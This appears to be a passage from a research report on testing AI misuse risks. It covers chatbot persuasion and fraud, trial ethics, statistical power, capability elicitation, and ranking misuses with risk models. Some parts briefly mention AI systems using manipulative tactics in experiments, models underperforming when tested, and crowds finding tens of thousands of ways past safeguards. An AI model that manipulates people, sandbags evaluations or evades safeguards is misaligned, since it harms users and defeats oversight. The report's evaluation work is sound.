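One reply to these doubts is that even a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters, 2% of them agree to talk to its chatbot, and the conversation changes the vote of 3% of those who do. Those 600 switched votes would reverse an election decided by 1,000 votes, because each switch changes the margin by two.

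However, the conversations have to take place close to the vote. If they take place months before it and only 15% of the effect survives, 90 switched votes remain, which is too few to change the result. An equally successful campaign by the other side would cancel the effect.

Traditional campaigning, at $100 per persuaded voter, could also win those 600 votes for $60,000. A chatbot, at $48 to $74 per voter, could do it for about $29,000 to $44,000. On these figures, AI makes an existing method cheaper by about half at most. The estimate is from 2025, though, and better models or easier access to voters would lower the chatbot's cost.

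The argument from scale is stronger for fraud, because a fraudster doesn't need to persuade a majority or cause a lasting change of belief. If one conversation in 1,000 leads a victim to hand over $5,000, each conversation is worth $5 on average. That could be profitable if a conversation costs a few cents, but an experiment with a few hundred people would probably show no effect.

### What researchers may not try on people

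Asking for consent can change what an experiment measures. In the experiments on the US, Canadian and Polish elections, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning may have put some people on guard and made others listen more closely. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

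Kreps and Kriner couldn't ask the legislators for consent without spoiling the test. Their university reviewed the ethics of the design more closely than usual, and they told some legislators about it afterwards. The letters were harmless, but the deception still took time away from real constituents. At the reported response rates, legislators' offices answered about 5,300 letters from people who didn't exist.

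Researchers who deceive participants normally debrief them afterwards by explaining the deception. Google DeepMind's participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz. This works well for invented supplements, which nobody can buy. Debriefing may not restore a participant's original opinion about a real political issue, especially as some effects last for months. Researchers can at least avoid pushing everyone in the same direction. The 707 issues in the 2025 experiments were politically balanced, and the US election study had chatbots for both candidates.

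Some harms are too serious to test even with consent and debriefing. No responsible ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people to hand over their savings or commit violence. Akbulut and colleagues limited the stakes to bonuses of a few dollars. This is a problem for regulators because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment can't produce harm on that scale, so it can provide only indirect evidence of whether a model would fall under the ban.

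Goldstein and Sastry suggest experiments that also benefit the people tested, such as adding AI-written messages to phishing training that a company has already planned. Testers can also use simulated participants, which lets the AI behave more aggressively without hurting anyone. But simulated participants may not draw out the same behaviour from the AI. When Google DeepMind replaced people with language models playing their part, 64.5% of the AI's replies under explicit steering used manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% with real people. Simulated participants also can't show whether a real person would have handed over money.

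Publishing the results also carries a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each participant's opinion changed could help someone train a more persuasive model.

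## What a test that finds little or nothing can rule out

Several of the trials described so far found no significant benefit from AI, which means only that chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups. The claim that any effect is smaller than a doubling is much stronger, because it rules out some effects that would matter. A trial with three people per group will almost never detect an effect, so its failure to find a benefit is hardly evidence of safety.

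Anyone who concludes from a poor test result that a system is safe against some misuse has to accept four premises:

1. The testers drew out the system's full ability, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.
2. The test covered what attackers would do.
3. The test was large enough to reveal an effect that matters.
4. The result still applies to today's systems.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower limit on a system's abilities but not an upper one, because a system that fails might succeed with better tools or more training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. For misuse, however, testers need only find what attackers could get the system to do. Barnett and Thiergart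 think that good testers could do this in principle, at least when the attackers are amateurs, but that current tests fall short.

In an invented example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, there is a 70% chance that testers draw out the ability, an 80% chance that they test the right task, and an 80% chance that the trial is large enough. A dangerous model would then pass about 55% of the time. If 95% of harmless models also pass, a pass lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 20% to only about 13%. That chance would fall to 11% if the trial had a 95% chance of being large enough, or to 9% if testers instead had a 95% chance of drawing out the ability.

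### Sixty failures in a row

If a system fails 60 independent tries at a task, testers can put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5% on its success rate. The bound is the success rate p at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 and p = 4.9%. For n failures in a row, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 failures and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000.

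A bound of 5% may not be reassuring, because a system that succeeds 4.9% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 60 tries. The bound holds only if the tries were independent, and 60 tries with the same poor instructions may provide little more evidence than one.

A test that finds little or nothing rules out even less when attackers can make far more tries than testers did. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) considers how to use a fixed number of runs on each benchmark problem to estimate the share of problems a model would solve at least once in many more runs. The results give a useful lower bound on that share. But if some problems remain unsolved, the upper bound is close to 100%, because the model may have a chance of solving each of them that is too small to show up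 in a hundred tries but likely to produce a success in a million.

### How large a trial has to be

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a test that looks only for an improvement and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.64. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and for 95% power it is 1.64.

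In the Active Site laboratory trial, which had about 77 people per group, 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks. A trial of that size and baseline has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to roughly 20%. Smaller effects need many more people:

| Success rate with AI, from a 6.6% baseline | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (double) | 250 | 440 |
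| 19.8% (triple) | 78 | 137 |
| 33% (five times) | 25 | 44 |

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

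Many trials are far smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with eight people per group and one with ten, both reported as "not significant" without figures. Suppose each person in a trial with eight per group either succeeds or fails, and only one person in the group without AI succeeds. At least six of the eight people with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

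### Showing that an effect is small

Once a trial is over, the range of effects compatible with its results is more informative than its planned power. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group was 0.79 times as likely as the comparison group to complete the core tasks, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling but excludes a fivefold increase.

If 11 people with AI had succeeded instead of four, the difference would still not have been statistically significant, but the range would have included a more than fivefold increase. Describing both results as "no significant difference" would hide the fact that they rule out different sizes of increase.

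Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for this reason. Researchers set a limit, the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the results exclude effects at least that large. On its main measure, the Active Site trial would pass with a limit of five times the baseline but fail with a limit of twice the baseline. Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one they already know the results exclude.

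Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect they are looking for. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and missing the danger would cost $100 million. Raising the power from 80% to 95% would then save $1.5 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the extra participants cost less than that.

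Adding participants will not correct a flaw in the design, such as AI use by the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants may use AI at home or hear about the task from each other. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Under the standard, developers should also state what their trials have enough statistical power to show.

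### Drawing out a system's full ability

Better elicitation can turn a low score into a high one. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws, all of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and working methods, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

Such gains have several sources. Clearer instructions can stop a system from solving the wrong problem. Tools let it run a program and see the error instead of guessing, and extra tries let it correct mistakes. Further training can remove refusals or improve a skill the system only partly has.

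*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how scores change when testers let models work for longer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added an average of 11.7 percentage points. Nearly doubling an already generous limit on a software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points. All ten models tested on cybersecurity puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally did better with large budgets, so a fixed limit may understate ability more with each generation.

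Testers can also stop too early because most models have levelled off. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models gained little on a set of hacking puzzles after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after 800. A call limit based on the typical model would have missed much of what DeepSeek v4 Flash could do.

In trials with people, it is up to the participants to draw out what the AI can do. In the Active Site trial, their use of the AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. METR says that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

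A system may also underperform when it is tested.

### Safety margins and incentives

Testers can't be sure they have seen a system's best performance, so developers can act before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. If a developer thinks a model would be dangerous at 60% on some test, and expects better tools to add up to 20 points before the next round of testing, the developer should add protections when the model scores 40%.

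Choosing the margin is difficult. A 20-point margin would have been far too small for the jump from 5% to 71%. Developers also use margins to cover the next model, assuming that weaker warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear at once.

The developer usually decides how large a margin to allow and how hard to look. Thorough elicitation takes skilled staff and computing, and a high score can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so a developer may have little commercial reason to spend another month trying to raise the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks for justifying its elicitation. The policy listed methods such as further training and tool use, but offered no evidence that they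 would match the efforts of likely attackers.

Testers have some advantages over attackers, because a developer can give them a version of the model without safeguards and let them train it on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages depend on security, because an attacker who steals the model can also remove its safeguards and train it. Attackers can do this to an open-weight model from the day of its release.

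### Attacks the test left out

The results of a well-run trial may not apply to attackers unlike its participants. METR notes that the Active Site trial directly tested only whether AI let novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

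Tests of safeguards can miss weaknesses too. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, points out that a model may refuse most harmful requests yet give usable help on the few it answers. Even if a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, an attacker can keep asking. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. A small team that finds none in a week has tried only a tiny part of what a large crowd would.

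### Results that go out of date

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Participants got two of those models partway through the trial, GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so the result mostly reflects older systems. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

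A finding that AI doesn't help can become outdated when the next model is released, or even for the same model as people become better at using it. Findings that AI does help tend to stay relevant, because newer models rarely lose an ability that older ones had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and AI system.

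The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial, a mix of biology and biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. After learning the result, 65 of them answered a second survey. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030 (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

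These predictions may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected, and the forecasters did not yet know about the improvements in advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models.

### Checking benchmarks with regular trials

METR hopes to get round this timing problem with its proposed twice-yearly trials to check benchmarks. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial is not unusually expensive. Finding people who can run one well is a bigger obstacle than money, and METR suggests building permanent teams, with companies sharing the cost or government institutes doing the work.

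Regular trials would be a clear improvement, but they would still be slow. If each trial took eight weeks and reporting took another six months, the models would be about eight months old when the results appeared. Faster reporting would help as much as more frequent trials. METR also mentions a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining as new models come out.

The trials would also need more statistical power. With the Active Site trial's size and baseline, researchers would probably miss a doubling of the success rate, and could wrongly conclude that a benchmark showing rapid progress had overstated that progress. Somewhat easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 62 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, compared with 250 at the 6.6% baseline.

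METR accepts that, even for a model a company runs itself, the proposal fails if the danger between trials is too great to accept or the trials are too far apart. The company also needs safeguards ready to switch on. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop, so METR advises companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed.

### Tests that overstate the danger

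Before the Active Site results, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%, respectively. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them. METR concludes that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

Leaked answers can make a benchmark score misleading. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 58%, although its real ability is 40%.

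Testers can also give too much help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit many answers to each question and got credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but 9 when they didn't. Such help may be realistic for cyberattacks, where a program can often check each step immediately, but not for laboratory work.

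A test in an artificial setting can overstate the risk by removing obstacles that would stop a real attacker, such as the need to obtain materials or avoid detection. *FUSE* points out that a test of knowledge alone also overstates the risk if the model would refuse to provide that knowledge. Refusals matter less for open models, whose users can remove them.

Efforts to avoid missing a danger also produce false alarms. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one. Repeating any test that gives a worrying result with new participants would catch most of these errors, but a dangerous model might stay in use during the delay.

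## How a test result changes a ranking of misuses

Governments and AI companies can't test every misuse or guard against all misuses equally well, so they need to prioritize. Where nobody has run tests, they usually have to rely on expert opinion.

### Ranking by expert opinion

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on AI and crime, whose results appeared in 2020. The 31 delegates came from universities, companies, the police, defence and government. They worked in small groups and rated possible crimes on four criteria:

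- harm to victims or society
- profit to the criminal, which could be money, terror or damage to someone's reputation
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime would be
- difficulty of defeat, meaning how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

For each criterion, the groups arranged the crimes on a grid with one space at each extreme and four in the middle. The grid made them pick out the extreme cases without having to argue over the middling ones. The organisers merged similar crimes into 18 categories and averaged the groups' ratings.

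A crime's overall score was the lower of two sums: achievability plus difficulty of defeat, and harm plus profit. So a crime had to be both likely to succeed and damaging to rank high. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first. The others in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

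The ratings depended on what the delegates had in mind at the time. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, which supported the high rating for how achievable fake news was. The categories did not include AI-assisted biological weapons, although developers later put much of their testing effort into that misuse. Delegates rated the harm from AI-assisted stalking as low because each case targets one person, but no test of an AI system could settle whether harm should be counted that way.

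Six years later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. The survey, which MIT hosts, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable.

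MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists three of the 24 risks under misuse: weapons and cyberattacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; and disinformation, surveillance and influence. Weapons and cyberattacks tied with two risks outside the misuse group for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. Experts gave this risk a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12% if governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to prevent it.

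The order of the top five risks could easily change. Their average scores were between 3.44 and 3.49, and the number of experts who rated a risk ranged from 34 to 163. Ranking those five by the chance of catastrophe instead of average severity would move competition between AI developers from joint first to fourth. Saeri and colleagues also point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often think extreme outcomes are more likely than skilled forecasters do.

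The bigger problem for a tester is the breadth of the categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool, so a high rank for the category does little to help a developer decide what to test first.

### The criteria a test can inform

A performance test bears on some of the criteria behind these rankings much more than on others.

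| Criterion | What a test can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability | Success rate, cost and skill needed, with and without AI | Steps that nobody tested |
| Difficulty of defeat | How often the AI gets past the defences in the test | How defenders will adapt |
| Profit | What each success costs the attacker | What each success is worth |
| Harm | Very little | How much damage a success does |
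| Number of attempts | Indirect clues from cost and ease of use | How many people will try |

In the UCL scheme, test results would mostly affect the sum of achievability and difficulty of defeat. A crime's overall score is the lower of this sum and the sum of harm and profit. If a crime scores 1 on the first sum and 0.2 on the second, a test that raised the first to 2 would leave the overall score at 0.2. If the two sums were swapped, a test that raised achievability by 0.6 would lift the overall score from 0.2 to 0.8. Multiplying likelihood by harm avoids this inconsistency, because doubling the chance of success then doubles the expected harm of any crime.

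The MIT survey is harder to update. Each expert gave two sets of probabilities per risk, one with extra efforts at prevention and one without. Each set combined how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, so there is no separate success rate to replace when a test produces a new one.

Such a result wouldn't change a ranking based on severity alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar gap in computer security, where a widely used scoring system grades software flaws by their characteristics and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit them. If AI made one flaw far easier to exploit than another, scores based only on the flaws' characteristics could stay the same.

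### Moving, splitting and adding misuses

The simplest effect of a test result is to move a misuse up or down the ranking. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack, which was a reason to rank autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks higher. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a reason to rank virus production by novices lower than benchmark scores alone would suggest, at least for 2025 models.

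A result can also show that some forms of a broad misuse deserve more concern than others. In a hypothetical example from Goldstein and Sastry, red-teamers find it plausible that an AI system could help people exploit software flaws, which raises concern about hacking in general. Performance tests may then show that the system is best at exploiting one class of flaw in web applications. That class then belongs near the top of the ranking, and other kinds of hacking can go lower. Goldstein and Sastry expect the finding to lead to further red-teaming.

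Without such a split, an average can understate the danger to some organisations. Suppose there are ten equally common classes of flaw, and AI raises an attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points on one class and by 1 point on each of the others. The average gain is 3.9 points, but the gain could approach 30 points against an organisation whose software mostly has flaws of the first class, and would be only 1 point against an organisation with no such flaws.

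For biological weapons, it may make more sense to split the misuse by type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users:

- Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical skill.
- Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information.
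- Insiders can get round checks and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective.
- States have specialist staff and advanced laboratories, so even a modest improvement could matter more.

A test showing that a model gives novices little help is a reason to lower the ranking of misuse by lone actors, but not by other actors. Similarly, a large gain in planning ability should raise concern about planning more than concern about a complete biological attack. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the hardest stages of such an attack are currently those that need physical work and hands-on skill.

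Tests can also add misuses that were not on the list. In the petition experiments, the AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the petition. A list that contains only "changing voters' minds" would miss a related misuse, using AI to push existing supporters into harassment or unrest. Signing a petition is very different from taking part in either, so testers would first have to test whether the AI can push people to do so at all.

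### A worked example

A simple formula shows how a test can reverse a ranking:

added harm = attempts × harm per success × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

Misuse A might be a common fraud, and misuse B might be a rare but much more damaging attack. The attempt counts, harm amounts and success rates here are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Misuse A | Misuse B |
|---|---|---|
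| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 1,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI, as claimed | 10% | 1% |
| Success rate with AI, as measured | 8% | 0.14% |
| Added harm, as claimed | 80 | 90 |
| Added harm, as measured | 60 | 4 |

Before the tests, B ranks slightly above A, with an added harm of 90 compared with 80. The test of A roughly confirms the claim about it, and A's added harm falls to 60. AI was claimed to make success at B ten times as likely, but in the test it made success only 1.4 times as likely. B's added harm therefore falls to 4, and B now ranks below A.

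A measured gain is always uncertain. The 1.4-fold gain, used here only as an illustration, is the estimate Hong and colleagues got by combining all the tasks in their laboratory trial. The upper end of their 95% range was about 2.6-fold. With a gain that large, B would add 16 units of harm, still well below A's 60.

The reversal depends on how severe B is. If each success did 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, B would add 40 units at the measured gain, ranking below A, and 160 at the upper bound, ranking far above it. The two misuses rank equally when B's harm per success is 15,000 units at the measured gain, or 3,750 at the upper bound. Between those values, the order depends on how large the true gain is. A bigger trial could narrow the range of plausible gains, but it wouldn't show whether B's harm per success is 1,000 or 10,000 units.

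Ranking the misuses by total expected harm, rather than only by the harm AI adds, may change the order again. With a harm of 10,000 per success and the measured success rates, B causes 140 units of harm a year in total and A causes 80, although AI adds more harm through A (60) than through B (40). A police force deciding where to send investigators might reasonably put B first, while a company deciding which requests its model should refuse might put A first.

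### When AI changes the number of attempts

So far the example has assumed that the same number of people try with and without AI. Cheaper and easier tools could attract more attackers, or let each one try more often. The formula then becomes:

added harm = harm per success × (attempts with AI × success rate with AI − attempts without AI × success rate without AI)

Suppose B's harm is again 1,000 per success, and the availability of AI raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20. B's added harm then rises from 4 to 18. Even if AI gave attackers no help, ten extra attempts by people who wrongly believed it would help would add 10 units of harm, more than the 4 units from the measured gain alone. At 50 attempts, B's added harm reaches 60, the same as A's.

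Attempts at A would probably increase too, because fraud is easy to repeat. If cheap AI tripled them to 3,000, A's added harm would rise from 60 to 220, and B would need about 164 attempts to match that.

These changes are much larger than the difference between 10% and 8% in the test of A. A trial can give some indication of them by showing that AI makes a task faster or easier, but evidence on how many people would try the task has to come from other sources, such as crime records, investigations or expert estimates.

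### Models that link test scores to harm

Quantitative risk modellers try to estimate all these numbers together. They describe how an attack leads to harm, assign a number to each part of that path, and estimate how AI changes each number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the term "key risk indicator" for a measurement used as indirect evidence of risk, such as a benchmark score.

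An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked cybersecurity experts how much a model's help would change an attacker's chance of creating working malware, given the model's results on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The experts thought that models available at the time helped slightly, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would help meaningfully.

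Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the idea to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the harm without AI from past cases, crime data and expert review. The yearly harm is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.
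2. Divide the attack into the steps that must all succeed. The chance of overall success is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on.
3. Show experts a benchmark task and ask how each number would change if attackers had an AI able to solve it. Repeat this with harder tasks.
4. Draw many random values from the experts' ranges to get a range for the total harm.

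The factors multiply, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a yearly harm of $10 million. If AI increased the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 20% and the success rate from 5% to 7%, the harm would roughly double to $20 million, although none of the changes looks dramatic. Errors multiply too, so a modeller who overestimated each of the four factors by half would overestimate the total about fivefold.

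According to the models, the AI of autumn 2025 had increased the expected harm for seven of the nine kinds of attack. No single factor was the main cause across all nine. The estimates were even higher for an AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks.

The ranking among the nine attacks is much less reliable. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase from the AI of 2025, but the estimates depended on Cybench and on BountyBench, a benchmark of flaws in real software. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark measures social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing relies on. The phishing trials described earlier would be a more direct basis for that estimate.

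Human experts also made estimates for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had a language model generate estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

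On the ransomware attack, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%, and predicted a much smaller rise in total harm. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. The models are therefore weakest at estimating these quantities, which performance tests can't provide.

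For espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models estimated less expected harm with the AI of 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools could slow skilled attackers down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. Narrowing a range that has a long upper tail lowers the average by itself, so at least part of the apparent reduction may come from the method.

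Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They say two models may disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree about which of three protective measures is most valuable. They consider such agreement a good sign, and recommend comparing several imperfect models instead of looking for a single best one.

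Two risk models that rely on the same benchmark and similar experts may share the same mistake, so their agreement is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. In the worked example, a second modeller who rated both misuses ten times as harmful would get the same order, but one who rated only B ten times as harmful might reverse it. It is therefore worth asking which single assumption would change the order.

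Flood modellers can check their predictions against real floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI misuse this way, because the catastrophes it describes have not happened. Modellers can still test how much the result changes when they change an input. A rough estimate may be enough to decide what to study next, while deciding whether a risk is tolerable calls for a cautious upper estimate. In the more severe version of the example, the rough estimate for B would be 40 and the cautious upper estimate would be 160.

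### Easy tests, untested harms and switching attackers

Rankings that respond to test results may draw attention towards whatever is easy to test. A company can run a hacking benchmark on every new model, but *BioTIER* describes uplift studies in biology as expensive, slow and constrained by ethics. Jackson and colleagues see the same tendency in risk modelling, where people can end up quantifying whatever they have data on, even if it isn't the most important part of the path to harm.

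One remedy is to choose tests by how much their results could change the order. Suppose that, before any testing, A's added harm could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 80, and B's anywhere from 0 to 200. Testing B could move it far above or far below A, while testing A would only refine a number that is already fairly well known, so testing B may be the better use of money even at several times the price. Murray and colleagues hope that risk models will help evaluators choose by showing where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty most. This doesn't help when the most informative test would be unethical or impossible, as may well be the case for B.

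Misuses without a test result may also look safe. If a list showed A's measured 60 and left B blank, a hurried reader might take the blank for a zero. Untested misuses could also rank too high if tests tend to shrink exaggerated claims, because nobody has checked the claims about them. For example, B's claimed 90 would put it above A's measured 60.

Both mistakes become less likely if every entry has a range and a note of the evidence behind it. B would then appear as "0 to 200, expert opinion only", next to A's narrower measured range. The list will still be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model covering only some of the ways to cause harm may give a lower limit on the total. Such a model can help compare protective measures, but it can't support a claim that the overall risk is acceptably small.

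Attackers can also change their methods in response to defences, which makes any fixed ranking less useful. Most current risk models describe one typical attack against one assumed set of defences. Murray and colleagues mention that the criminal group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. A ranking that put data encryption near the top would have become less relevant to that group without any change in AI.

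Switching to another misuse reduces the benefit of acting on a test result but doesn't usually remove it. Suppose a safeguard stops AI from helping with A, which prevents 60 units of added harm. Half of the 1,000 attempts at A then move to a similar fraud with the same harm per success, where AI raises the success rate from 2% to 6%. AI's help with those 500 attempts adds 20 units of harm, so the safeguard prevents a net 40 units.

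How easily attackers can switch methods depends on what they want. Someone after money can replace phishing with blackmail, so it makes sense to assess those methods together and test the likely replacements before adding a safeguard against one of them. A group that wants to cause mass deaths has fewer alternatives, and each may require different skills and materials, so a safeguard against one method could prevent more of the harm that AI would otherwise add.

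## Decisions based on test results, and comparison with recorded misuse

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to estimate the risk of a man-made outbreak before and after they learned the result of the Active Site trial, which gives an unusually clear record of how much one result changed their minds.

### How forecasters revised their estimates

The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. All three groups overestimated how often the novices would succeed. The superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% success without AI and 16% with it, and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues found that chance could explain these differences between groups, so the differences are weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more here than knowledge of viruses.

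The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

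That is a modest revision, given that the median forecaster had expected about five times as many successes in the AI group as there were. But the trial tested novices with models from 2025, while the estimate was for 2028 and also covered outbreaks caused by accidents, experts and governments. If novices with AI had accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, ruling them out completely would still have left 0.2%. A 0.2% chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people amounts to 200 expected deaths in that year.

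The forecasters also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Answers like these are useful because they commit people to an interpretation before they know the result.

Estimates were closer together in the second survey. The trial may not fully explain this, because by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers.

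An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, linked better test performance to higher risk. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models now do better than most virologists on tests of that kind. Someone who relied on benchmarks might therefore have raised their estimate severalfold, while the typical forecaster who saw the laboratory result cut theirs by a third. The surveys asked different people different questions, but much of the disagreement about this risk seems to depend on which kind of test people trust.

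Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* proposes extending the trial's method to people with more training, such as doctoral students, and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis. The trial did not lead Anthropic to relax its protections. Four months after the results appeared, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with stricter limits on biology questions than its earlier models had. These limits don't conflict with the results, because the trial did not test models released in 2026.

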